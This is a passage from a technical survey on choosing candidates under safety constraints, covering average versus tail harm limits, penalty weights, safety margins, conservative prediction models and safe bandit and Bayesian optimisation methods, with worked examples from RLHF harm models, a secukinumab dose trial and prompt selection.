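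Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness both reflect overall quality. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. Another possibility is that the Beaver models share errors with LARA's own scoring models, which were trained on preference data that an overlapping group of researchers collected. Human ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

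### Meeting an average limit with severe harm

A limit of 0.1 on average harm permits full harm in one case out of ten. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a harmless candidate worth 0.5 and a candidate with a harm of 1. The harmful candidate is worth 0.6 on nine tasks and 0.9 on the tenth. With a penalty of λ = 0.2 per unit of harm, the harmful candidate scores 0.4 on the nine tasks, so the selector picks the harmless one. On the tenth, the harmful candidate scores 0.7 and the selector picks it. The average harm is 0.1, so the selector meets the limit.

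If the 0.1 limit applied to each choice instead of to the average, the feasibility rate would be 90%, and the one violation would cause ten times the permitted harm. Any weight above 0.4 would prevent that violation, but a search for the smallest weight that meets the average limit would stop before reaching 0.4. The harm is also concentrated in the choices where it adds the most utility, which may all involve a single kind of request or group of users.

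One alternative is to limit the tail of the harm distribution. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses conditional value at risk, the average harm in a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. In the ten-task example, this tail average is 1.0. A selector that caused a harm of 0.1 on every task would have the same overall average but a tail average of 0.1. In tests with simulated robots, tail limits worked where a robot could reliably produce safe, high-reward episodes, as in the locomotion tasks. Where safe and useful candidates are scarce, a stricter limit does not produce more of them.

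*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of harm with a reference model's. The new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This prevents it from lowering its average harm while making severe harm more common. But if the reference model causes full harm in one case out of ten, the constraint allows the new model to do so equally often.

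*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation. A rule that harm may exceed 0.1 in at most 5% of cases would exclude the selector in the ten-task example, but it would not limit how severe the harm could be in those 5%.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate limit for each training example. In training Llama 2 7B to refuse unsafe requests, it compares this approach with penalties and average limits. A single fixed penalty was too strong for safe prompts and too weak for unsafe ones. Adjusting the penalty's weight to meet an average limit made the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but its probability of refusing varied more from prompt to prompt.

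With a limit on each example, the refusal rate reached 99.8%. The model then won 45.0% of comparisons with the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, where 50% would be a tie. A limit on every training example does not guarantee that the model will meet the limit on a new prompt.

### Candidates that no weight selects

A penalty can also miss the right choice when all its estimates are perfect. Take three candidates:

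| Candidate | Utility | Safety | Score with weight w on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.5w |
| R | 0 | 1.0 | w |

With a safety threshold of 0.5, Q is the right choice, because P is unsafe and R is useless. Q outscores P only if the penalty weight w is above 1.2, and outscores R only if w is below 0.8. No weight satisfies both, so the selector picks P when w is below 1 and R when it is above 1.

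The average score of P and R is 0.5 + 0.5w, which is always 0.1 higher than Q's score, so at least one of them must beat Q. A selector that chose P and R equally often would average 0.5 on both utility and safety. Judged by these averages, it would beat Q, although half of its choices would have no safety.

The same problem affects systems that let an operator adjust the weight. In the prompt-selection method of Zhang and colleagues, the score is w times utility plus (1 − w) times safety, and w can change with the setting, for example in a mode for children. No value of w from 0 to 1 would make that score select Q, so the operator could make the system safer only by switching from P to R.

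Whether this matters depends on the candidates. If Q's utility were 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would win for weights between 0.8 and 1.2. A large pool often contains candidates close to each desired level of safety, but a candidate still can't win at any weight if it lies below the straight line between two others on a graph of utility against safety.

### Penalising only the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the penalty only to harm above the limit d, as Peng and colleagues do:

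û(x) − λ max(ĥ(x) − d, 0).

If harm is 1 minus safety and the limit is 0.5, the scores of P, Q and R become 1.0 − 0.5λ, 0.4 and 0. Q now has the highest score whenever λ is above 1.2.

The formula also limits how far the winner can exceed the limit, provided that at least one candidate is within it. The winner's score must be at least as high as that candidate's. The winner's excess harm, multiplied by λ, can therefore be no larger than its advantage in utility, so

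excess harm ≤ (highest utility − lowest utility) / λ.

With utilities between 0 and 1 and λ = 30, the excess is at most about 0.033. If a reward model's scores range from −10 to 10, the same λ gives a bound of about 0.67, which is useless when harm is measured from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues state the bound using the largest absolute reward instead of the range, which is correct only if rewards cannot be negative.

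When λ is very large and at least one candidate passes the filter, this rule makes the same choice as filtering and then ranking. If none passes, it returns the candidate with the lowest predicted harm instead of abstaining. The bound applies only to predicted harm, so a false acceptance incurs no penalty however large λ is.

Pandit and colleagues trained a language model with this kind of penalty and a new harm classifier. To test best-of-N, they drew ten answers to each of 80 prompts and used the penalised score to choose one. They did the same for the earlier method, Safe RLHF, and a human expert judged the chosen answers.

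| Chosen answers judged | Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 of 80 (61%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Safe and helpful | 44 of 80 (55%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |

The difference in safety is too large to be due to chance, but most of it seems to come from training rather than from choosing among ten samples. In a separate test with one answer per prompt, Pandit and colleagues' model gave safe answers 93.6% of the time and Safe RLHF 64.0%. These rates are close to the best-of-ten rates, although the prompts were a different random sample.

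The one-answer test also separated the effects of the harm model and the penalty:

| Harm model used in training | Penalty used in training | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted weight on all harm | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjusted weight on all harm | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed weight on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

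The new penalty alone raised safety by 6.3 percentage points and the new classifier alone raised it by 11.3, but together they raised it by 29.6. One reason may be that a strong penalty helps only if the harm scores are right. On 1,000 labelled answers from the Safe RLHF data, the older harm model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A version of the new classifier trained on the same data missed eight unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones.

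The best-of-ten and one-answer tests used prompts from a collection that Pandit and colleagues had assembled. They trained their classifier on another part of that collection, which probably gave their method an advantage.

The results also depended on λ. When Pandit and colleagues adjusted it between 3 and 10 during training, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, stayed above the harm limit. Fixing λ at 30 brought every answer within the limit, according to their classifier, but made even some safe answers much less helpful. The penalty applied to average harm during training, so it could still permit occasional severe harm. It applied to each candidate only when the system chose among the ten answers.

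### Safety margins

A safety margin keeps the threshold but demands more of the estimate. If e is the standard error of a safety estimate, the selector accepts a candidate only when

ŝ(x) ≥ t + z e.

The setting z is the number of standard errors by which a candidate's estimate must clear the threshold. The selector calculates the margin for each candidate, discards those that fall short, and ranks the rest by utility. A candidate with a noisier estimate needs a larger margin.

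Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the chooser begins with a flat prior, meaning that every level of true safety is equally plausible before the measurement. True safety then has a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with standard deviation e. For a candidate exactly at the cut-off, the probability of being feasible is Φ(z):

| z | Probability that a candidate at the cut-off is feasible |
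|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 1.645 | 95% |
| 2.33 | 99% |

Candidates further above the cut-off are more likely to be feasible. A developer can set the margin from calibration data instead of a table of the normal distribution.

In the secukinumab trial, the 150 mg dose had an adverse-event rate of 46.5%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The rate is half a standard error below the 50% limit, so with a flat prior the dose has about a 69% chance of truly meeting it. A 95% margin of about 11.5 points would lower the limit to 38.5%, and no dose in the trial had a rate below that, so the chooser would abstain. Accepting a measured rate of 46.5% at the 95% level would require a standard error of about 2.1 points, which would take about 550 patients on that dose instead of about 47.

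**The utility given up.** Let U(q) be the highest utility among candidates whose true safety is at least q. Without a margin, the selector aims for U(t). With one, it aims for U(t + ze). If there are many closely spaced candidates and the margin is small, the loss is

U(t) − U(t + ze) ≈ z e k,

where k is the local exchange rate, the utility lost for each extra unit of safety near the threshold.

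For example, if k is 0.8, e is 0.05 and z is 1.645, the margin is 0.082 and the loss is about 0.066. If better measurement halves the error to 0.025, the margin also halves and the loss falls to about 0.033. When the error comes from averaging independent measurements, halving it takes four times as many measurements.

The formula is a straight-line approximation. If each further unit of safety requires giving up more utility than the last, the loss grows faster than the margin. With only a few candidates, the loss rises in jumps, because a larger margin has no effect until it excludes the current choice. The loss is zero if the most useful candidate is far enough inside the threshold to satisfy the margin.

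The table's percentages rely on the flat prior and can be too optimistic. Suppose true safety in the pool averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.70, and the standard error e is also 0.10. A candidate at the 95% cut-off has an estimate of about 0.86. After shrinkage, its expected safety is only 0.68, and it has about a 40% chance of being feasible. To reach 95%, its estimate would have to be 4.3 standard errors above the threshold, or about 1.13, which is impossible if the scale ends at 1.

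A larger pool can also weaken the protection a margin gives. In the earlier example of 100 candidates that all lie two standard errors below the threshold, a margin with z = 1.645 lowers the chance that at least one passes from about 90% to 1.3%. With the same margin and 10,000 such candidates, that chance is about 74%. A developer who draws more candidates may therefore need a larger margin to keep the same protection.

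A margin can also help keep average harm within a limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit. They then test the trained model's safety separately, using an upper confidence bound on its harm.

The safety margin is calculated the same way as for a single candidate. If 1,000 test answers have harm scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.032, and a 95% margin is 0.052. The model would pass a limit of zero only if its measured average were −0.052 or lower. The margin protects against an unlucky sample of test answers, but individual answers can still be harmful.

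### Cautious predictions

Another approach is to train the model to predict lower scores where it has little evidence, whereas penalties and margins change how the selector uses the scores. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) developed an influential version in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. It is meant for designing things such as proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials when the designer has records of past experiments but cannot run new ones during the search.

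An ordinary model fits the recorded designs and then guesses the value of new ones. A search for the highest prediction tends to find designs whose value the model overestimates. Trabucco and colleagues look for such designs during training and lower their predicted values:

1. Take a recorded design and change it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the model's prediction fastest. After 50 steps, the result is a design that the model rates highly but nobody has tested.
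2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for the new design and raise its prediction for recorded designs.
3. In the same adjustment, fit the measured values of the recorded designs, so that the model stays accurate where it has data.
4. Repeat with other recorded designs as the model changes.

The quantity that training minimises is

½ × (mean squared error on recorded designs) + α × (mean prediction for new designs − mean prediction for recorded designs).

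If the setting α is too small, the model may still overestimate untested designs, and if it is too large, the model predicts such poor values for everything outside the records that the search never leaves them. The right α also depends on the scale of the values being predicted. Trabucco and colleagues therefore set a limit on the difference between the two mean predictions and let the training procedure adjust α to meet it.

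Under several assumptions, the model provably does not overestimate designs close to the recorded ones. The final search takes 50 steps, as in training, so it stays in the region where training lowered the model's predictions. A best-of-N selector is less protected against overestimates, because its candidates come from a separate source and may lie outside that region. In the experiments, the method was among the best on four of seven tasks and outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall.

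### Too much caution about unfamiliar designs

Lowering predictions can rule out good candidates as well as bad ones. Suppose a familiar candidate has a predicted and true utility of 0.60, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted utility of 0.75. If caution lowers the second prediction by 0.20, to 0.55, the selector picks the familiar candidate. This avoids a loss of 0.20 if the unfamiliar candidate's true utility is 0.40, but gives up a gain of 0.20 if it is 0.80. The best amount of caution depends on how often high predictions for unfamiliar candidates are wrong, which the old data may not show.

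A step-by-step search may also have to pass through unfamiliar designs to reach a good one. *ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studies this in problems where some features of a design are fixed. The paper calls these problems "constrained", but they have no safety threshold. The search starts from poor designs, which may be far from the better ones. If the model wrongly predicts low values for the designs in between, the search stops before it reaches the better ones.

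Chen and colleagues tested this on a mathematical function with three inputs and several peaks. They removed the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst points, then trained the models on the remaining 10,000. The search started from low-scoring points, with one of the three inputs fixed.

| Model that guided the search | Mean true value reached | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting points) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
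| Ordinary model | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2.59 |
| Conservative objective model | 1.13 | 1.03 | 2.68 |
| ROMO, better version | 1.82 | 2.29 | 3.72 |

The conservative model often led the search to stop at points that were not peaks of the true function. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model had underestimated the surrounding points, creating false peaks. It still did slightly better than the ordinary model, so some caution seems to have helped.

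ROMO still makes cautious predictions. For each new design, it retrieves similar recorded designs and uses a weighted combination of their measured values to help predict the new design's value. A second model learns to stay close to these predictions and, on average, to exceed them by no more than a set amount. The search uses the combined prediction of both models. ROMO therefore bases its caution on data from similar designs, whereas the method of Trabucco and colleagues lowers predictions for whatever designs its search reaches.

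The advantage was smaller on a practical task, balancing the load between mobile-phone base stations by adjusting 36 of 138 settings. The starting average was 82.0. ROMO scored 94.4, the ordinary model 93.2 and the conservative model 92.2. The ordinary model's score varied by about 1.8 points between runs, so these differences are weak evidence that the conservative model was too cautious.

### Caution about utility and caution about safety

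A cautious utility model does not by itself make the choices safe. In the four-candidate example, the selector returned the unsafe candidate A even with perfect utility scores, because the filter had overestimated A's safety.

A cautious utility model lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates, which improves safety only when those candidates also happen to be the dangerous ones. A well-studied molecule may be both potent and toxic, and the model would not lower its score. The developer therefore also needs a cautious safety model, which predicts lower safety for candidates unlike those in its data.

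### Learning the order instead of the value

After filtering, a selector uses utility scores only to rank the remaining candidates, so a correct ranking matters more than accurate values. Suppose three candidates have true utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. One model predicts 0.70, 0.72 and 0.30, and another predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The first model has a smaller root-mean-square error, 0.13 compared with 0.31, but its scores would lead the selector to choose the second candidate instead of the best one. The second model underestimates all three utilities but ranks the candidates correctly.

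Developers can train a model for this directly with comparisons, as they already do for many reward models. In the Bradley–Terry model, which LARA's reward model uses, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(−[û(a) − û(b)])).

A ranking model is trained on comparisons between candidates, so only the difference between two scores matters, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This avoids underestimating the whole pool out of caution. But the model can still rank a bad, unfamiliar candidate first if its training comparisons included nothing similar.

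A safety filter needs accurate safety predictions because it compares each one with a threshold. A model could rank every candidate's safety correctly and still accept all of them or none.

Safe RLHF's harm model therefore learns from both comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, but Pandit and colleagues show that the two can conflict. In their example, a harm score above zero means "unsafe". One answer is very safe, with a score of −0.9, and a second is also safe but slightly more harmful. Each comparison between them pushes the second answer's score up, while each "safe" label pushes it down. When there are more than about 1.7 comparisons for every label, the best-fitting score for the second answer is above zero, so the model wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

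Pandit and colleagues avoid this by training their classifier only on labels. A selector can learn utility from comparisons and safety from labels or measurements on a fixed scale.

### A margin combined with a distance limit

A margin based on past errors can be far too small for a candidate unlike anything in the data. A distance limit addresses this by rejecting candidates too far from the recorded ones. Trabucco and colleagues describe earlier design methods that also keep the search close to the data.

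Suppose a company wants to run a cart at the highest speed that still lets it stop within 1.5 metres. The cart's true stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed in metres per second. The company has test results spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second and fits a straight line to them. The line predicts that the stopping distance in metres equals the speed minus 0.17, with a typical error of 0.075 metres.

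| Rule | Speed chosen | Predicted stopping distance | True stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| 95% margin | 1.54 | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| 95% margin, and no speed above 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.22 | – | 1.50 |

The margin of 0.12 metres reflects errors at speeds up to 1 metre per second, and the straight line is much less accurate beyond them. The distance limit prevents the violation here, but the chosen speed is 0.12 metres per second lower than it would be with perfect knowledge. The limit's protection also depends on how distance is measured. The stopping distance might depend on the cart's load as well as its speed, and a check based on speed alone would then allow a familiar speed with an unusually heavy load.

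In a real stopping test at the chosen speed, the cart would stop in 1.21 metres, so the company could use it at that speed. But the prediction would be wrong by 0.28 metres, nearly four times the typical error, so the company would know not to trust the model at higher speeds.

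## Finding a feasible candidate by testing

In the cart example, the company runs one stopping test, at a speed it has already chosen. If it can pay for more tests, it can use each result to decide what to test next, and choose a speed at the end. On an empty track, a cart that overshoots does no harm, so only the final speed has to be feasible, but in a busy warehouse the cart has to stop in time on every test.

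Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, define separate requirements for finding the best candidate and for testing safely. An algorithm is *δ-PAC* (for "probably approximately correct") if it identifies the best candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. It is *δ-safe* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never tests an infeasible candidate.

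An algorithm can meet either demand without the other. A company that tests the cart only at walking pace is safe throughout but never finds the best speed. Researchers who give hundreds more patients 300 mg of secukinumab to confirm that it exceeds the adverse-event limit may end up recommending the right dose, but only after many unsafe tests.

### How many tests a choice needs

When only the final choice has to be feasible, the problem is a form of *best-arm identification*, named after the arms of slot machines. The chooser repeatedly tests a finite set of candidates, gets a noisy result each time, and stops once confident which candidate is the best feasible one.

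The number of tests needed depends on how close the candidates are to the limits and to each other. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many tests, so the number needed to detect a gap is proportional to 1/gap². For example, showing that a dose is within a limit takes 25 times as many tests when the gap is 2 percentage points as when it is 10.

Cai and Kandasamy use this to measure the difficulty of a whole problem. The chooser must prove that the winner meets every limit and beats every other feasible candidate. For each other candidate, it is enough to prove either that it breaks a limit or that it is less useful than the winner. The table applies their formula to the secukinumab trial, treating the measured rates as the true ones. The response rates for placebo (34%) and 25 mg (36%) again come from the trial's abstract, since Cai and Kandasamy's paper swaps them.

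| Dose | Cheapest proof | Gap (points) | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Fewer responses than 150 mg | 12.5 | 64 |
| 25 mg | Fewer responses than 150 mg | 10.5 | 91 |
| 75 mg | Too many adverse events | 11.2 | 80 |
| 300 mg | Too many adverse events | 11.0 | 83 |
| 150 mg | Within both limits | 3.5 and 4.1 | 1,411 |

Proving that 150 mg is feasible accounts for about 82% of the total of 1,728. The 25 mg dose exceeds the adverse-event limit by only 1.9 points, so proving it infeasible would add 2,770 to the total. Showing that it helps fewer patients takes much less testing. The chooser has to prove that 75 mg is infeasible, because it has a slightly higher response rate than 150 mg.

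Cai and Kandasamy also prove that if results are normally distributed with a variance of 1, any method with an error probability of at most δ needs at least 2H ln(1/(2.4δ)) tests on average, where H is the total from the table. With δ = 0.1, that is about 4,900 tests. Yes-or-no outcomes have a variance of at most a quarter, which reduces the figure to roughly 1,200. The trial's 237 patients supplied about 700 yes-or-no results, spread almost evenly among the doses.

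The calculation counts each outcome as a separate test, although a patient in a trial provides all three outcomes at once. It better fits laboratory work, where chemists can measure a compound's potency, solubility and toxicity in separate experiments.

### Which test to run next

The chooser doesn't know the gaps in advance, so Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm estimates them as it goes. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound for the utility and each type of harm of every candidate, then repeats these steps:

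1. Among the candidates that could still have the highest utility, take the one with the best average so far and the one of the others with the highest upper bound. Test the utility of both.
2. For each of the two that is not yet proven feasible, test one type of harm as well. Choose the one that looks most likely to exceed its limit, giving some preference to those with few tests.
3. Drop a candidate once the lower bound on any harm is above the limit. Once a candidate is proven feasible, drop every other candidate whose upper bound on utility is below its lower bound.

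If one candidate is clearly the most useful but not yet proven feasible, the algorithm tests only its safety. It stops when it proves that candidate feasible, or when it has rejected every candidate and reports that none is feasible.

One simpler plan is to find all the feasible candidates and then compare their utility. Another is to find the most useful candidate and then check its safety. Cai and Kandasamy compared both plans with their algorithm in simulations with five candidates and three types of harm. They also tried an older method that measures everything on each test. The table shows how many tests each method used relative to their algorithm, averaged over ten runs.

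| Problem | Safety first | Utility first | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the least useful candidate is feasible | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
| All candidates are feasible | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| A mixture | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

A chooser who knew which kind of problem it faced could do slightly or considerably better with a simple plan, but the wrong plan takes about three times as many tests. Every method found the right candidate in all the experiments, although the setting allowed a 10% error rate. The confidence bounds are therefore probably wider than necessary, so all the methods run more tests than they need to.

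Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm also needed the fewest tests on simulated data based on the secukinumab trial. They left the utility-first plan out of their chart because it did so badly. This is probably because, after rejecting 300 mg, the plan has to establish whether 75 mg or 150 mg has the higher response rate before it checks whether 75 mg is safe. The gap between those two rates is 0.4 percentage points, so 1/gap² is 62,500.

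### Candidates very close to the limit

If the adverse-event rate at 150 mg were 49.9%, proving it was below 50% would add 1,000,000 to the total instead of 816. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by allowing a tolerance ε. With high probability, its algorithm returns a candidate whose utility is within ε of the best feasible utility and whose harm exceeds the limit by at most ε.

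The returned candidate may therefore be slightly infeasible. A chooser who cannot accept this can lower the harm limit by ε before starting, which reduces utility as much as any other safety margin of that size. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of tests needed in the hardest cases.

Camilleri and colleagues also point out that a chooser can reject a candidate as less useful only by comparing it with one already proven safe. Starting with a candidate well inside the limit can therefore help, even if it will not win. Suppose the trial had included a dose with a 45% response rate and adverse events in only 30% of patients. Proving that this dose met the adverse-event limit would add just 25 to the total, and the chooser could then use it to rule out the placebo long before settling whether 150 mg was safe.

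### Choosing a prompt with a fixed budget

Cai and Kandasamy fix the error probability and let the number of tests vary. Developers who pay for each test often have to fix the number of tests instead and let the error probability vary. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues study this problem for prompts that tell a language model how to summarise news articles.

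A model wrote 200 summarization prompts for each of two collections of articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and each set was then reduced to 100. Each test gave a small open model, Llama 3 8B or Gemma 7B, one prompt and a random article. Utility was the overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary. The constraint was on brevity, not safety, and applied to each prompt's average over many articles.

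The method eliminates prompts in rounds. In each round, it tests the remaining prompts and ranks them. Prompts that seem feasible come first, ordered by utility, followed by those that seem infeasible, ordered by how close they come to the threshold. It then drops the bottom of the list, so the remaining prompts get more tests. A second version uses a small neural network to predict a prompt's scores from its text, so testing one prompt also informs the estimates for similar ones.

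The final prompt's score was its true utility if its brevity reached 90% of the threshold, and zero otherwise. In the two most favourable of the four combinations of dataset and model, elimination with a large enough budget achieved over 80% of the best feasible utility (CNN/DailyMail with Llama 3) and over 90% (XSum with Gemma). A baseline that tested every prompt the same number of times achieved 20% to 50%. The table shows the average scores over 20 runs with 100 prompts and a budget of ten tests per prompt.

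| Articles and model | Equal testing | Elimination | Elimination with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Gemma | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.157 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 0.018 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Gemma | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.072 |

On XSum with Llama 3, equal testing was nearly as good as elimination. On CNN/DailyMail with Gemma, every method did badly. In the third row, equal testing scored about a ninth as much as elimination, which is worse than the range of 20% to 50%.

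Most of the baseline's loss seems to come from choosing infeasible prompts. With 30 prompts on CNN/DailyMail and Llama 3, its average score was 0.000 at three of the four budgets, so essentially every run chose a prompt that was too wordy. This fits the earlier finding that the top scorer among many noisy estimates often breaks the threshold. But the gap is surprisingly large after ten tests per prompt, and a comparison with stronger baselines, such as Cai and Kandasamy's two simple plans, would be more informative.

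Li and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the best feasible prompt falls exponentially with the budget. The proof assumes that scores are a linear function of a prompt's features, so it doesn't cover the version of the method that uses a neural network. It also assumes that at least one prompt is feasible. If none is, the method still returns an infeasible prompt, because it always keeps the last remaining one.

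### When no candidate is feasible

Testing may correctly show that no candidate is feasible, which leaves the chooser without a recommendation. One solution comes from *ranking and selection*, the study of how to compare simulated systems such as factory layouts. The chooser lists several thresholds in order of preference before testing, and the procedure recommends the best candidate under the strictest threshold that any candidate meets.

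For secukinumab, the list might allow adverse events in at most 40% of patients, then 50%, then 60%. No dose meets the 40% limit, so the procedure moves to 50% and recommends 150 mg. The same results show how each dose compares with every limit, so the procedure does not have to start again. If there is more than one type of harm, whoever writes the list must also decide which limit to relax first.

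Setting the list in advance stops the chooser from moving the limit to just above a favourite candidate's result. The spacing of the limits also matters, because the procedure has to prove that 150 mg exceeds 40% before it can move past that limit. The gap is 6.5 points, so 1/gap² is 237. If the strictest limit were 45%, the gap would be 1.5 points and 1/gap² would be 4,444.

### Keeping every test safe

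If every test must be feasible, the chooser needs a starting point already known to be safe and an assumption about how safety changes near that point. Wang and colleagues study a trial of several drugs, each with a known safe low dose. In their simplest case, harm is proportional to the dose.

Suppose the limit on harm is 1 and a drug causes 0.2 units of harm per milligram, so the highest safe dose is 5 mg. The researchers know that harm is proportional to dose, but they don't know the rate, so they start at 1 mg. Once they have tested enough to know the harm at that dose to within 0.1, they can be confident that it is at most 0.3 per milligram, so 3.3 mg must be safe. They then test at 3.3 mg until they know the harm to within 0.05, or 0.015 per milligram, which lets them go up to about 4.7 mg. Halving the error again at that dose lets them reach 4.9 mg.

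The researchers can stop testing a drug once the most benefit it could safely give is less than another drug has been shown to give. When Wang and colleagues assume only that harm rises with the dose, not that it rises in proportion, they allow tests slightly above the limit. They need this allowance to guarantee that the algorithm finds the best drug.

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* extends the idea to candidates with many adjustable settings. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, describe a leading method, SafeOpt. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the utility and safety of untested candidates from the results for similar ones. The model also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is larger for candidates unlike any already tested. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

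1. For each candidate, calculate the predicted safety minus β standard deviations. The *safe set* contains every candidate for which this lower bound clears the threshold, plus the known safe starting points.
2. Within the safe set, find the candidates that could have the highest utility, and those that could enlarge the safe set if a test went well.
3. Test whichever of these has the most uncertain prediction, and update the model.

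At the end, it recommends the member of the safe set with the highest lower bound on utility. If β is large enough, then with high probability all the tests are safe. But the formula for β requires a limit on how complicated the true safety function can be, which Zhang and colleagues note is hard to know in practice.

### A better region that the search cannot reach

A safe search can miss the best candidate even when its assumptions are right. Suppose a setting x runs from 0 to 10 and its utility is x/10. Its safety minus the threshold is |x − 5| − 1, so settings between 4 and 6 are unsafe and all others are feasible. The best choice is x = 10, with a utility of 1.0.

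The chooser knows only that x = 2 is safe and that safety changes by at most 2 per unit of x. For simplicity, each test measures safety exactly.

| Test at x | Safety found | Highest setting now proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 3.75 | 0.25 | 3.875 |

Each test covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the search never reaches 4 and ends with a utility just under 0.4, a shortfall of 0.6. Even a test at 4 would not prove that x = 8 is safe. The measured safety there would be 0, and the proof would require at least 8, because safety could fall by 2 for each of the four units in between.

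More tests on the same side do not help. A Gaussian process usually has the same difficulty, because its predictions are most uncertain far from the tested settings. The chooser needs either a second safe starting point beyond 6, perhaps from old records, or permission to run some unsafe tests.

### Allowing a stated rate of violations

Zhang and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt that permits violations up to a chosen rate. It adapts *online conformal prediction*, which adjusts the width of a model's error margins according to its recent mistakes. The algorithm keeps a tally that rises after each violation and falls after each safe test. A higher tally increases β, which shrinks the safe set.

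With 50 tests, a permitted violation rate of 30% and a tally that starts at zero, Zhang and colleagues' settings add 1.45 to the tally for each violation and subtract 0.55 for each safe test. The table shows how the tally changes after one violation.

| Stage | Tally | β |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After a violation | 1.45 | Infinite (starting points only) |
| After one safe test | 0.90 | 1.6 |
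| After two safe tests | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| After three safe tests | −0.20 | 0 |

Whenever the tally reaches 1, the algorithm can test only the known safe starting points, so it can't cause another violation until the tally falls. This keeps the violation rate within the target no matter how wrong the model is, as long as the starting points are safe and the safety measurements are exact. For noisy measurements, a second version counts a test as a violation unless the measurement clears the threshold by a buffer, and meets the target with a chosen probability.

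Like a chance constraint, the guarantee does not limit how severe the violations are. In this example, the algorithm also starts with no margin, so it can use up its allowed violations early. The target violation rate has to suit the number of tests, since one violation in 50 tests is already 2%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated problem with one adjustable setting. When the model's assumptions were right, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 tests and reached about 83% of the best feasible utility. The conformal version, with a permitted violation rate of 10%, reached 84.5%, a small gain for the extra risk. When safety changed less smoothly than the model assumed, SafeOpt's guarantee of no violations failed, while the conformal version kept violations within 10% and reached about 87.5%. Raising the permitted rate from 10% to 20% and 30% increased the conformal version's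 utility.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) adapts this method to a case where nobody can observe safety directly. A new treatment counts as safe if the patient does at most ω worse than they would have under standard care. Since the patient didn't receive standard care, the algorithm uses data from past patients to make a cautious upper estimate of what standard care would have achieved, and compares the actual result with that estimate.

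Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and the upper estimate for standard care is 14. The algorithm records a violation with ω = 1 but not with ω = 3, even if standard care would have lowered the pressure by only 10. If it records violations often, the algorithm falls back on standard care.

In tests with a chemical-reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, Avery and colleagues found that a larger ω led to fewer fallbacks and a higher best safe utility. Most of the violations the algorithm recorded were not real, so at a small ω it was often more cautious than necessary. But a larger ω also permits worse outcomes for patients, because it changes what counts as safe. The permitted violation rate instead changes how often a test may be unsafe.

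Each additional estimate uses up part of that permitted rate. If the overall limit is 5% and one estimate can be wrong 1% of the time, the algorithm has to keep recorded violations to about 4%, or to about 1% with four such estimates.

### Measures for each demand

| Measure | Only the final choice must be feasible | Every test must be feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability | Chance that the final choice is wrong | The same, and separately the chance of any unsafe test |
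| Number of tests | The main cost | A secondary cost |
| Violations during the search | Relevant only if failed tests are expensive | The main measure, with the largest violation |
| Shortfall of the final choice | From the best feasible utility | From the best feasible utility, including regions the search could not reach |

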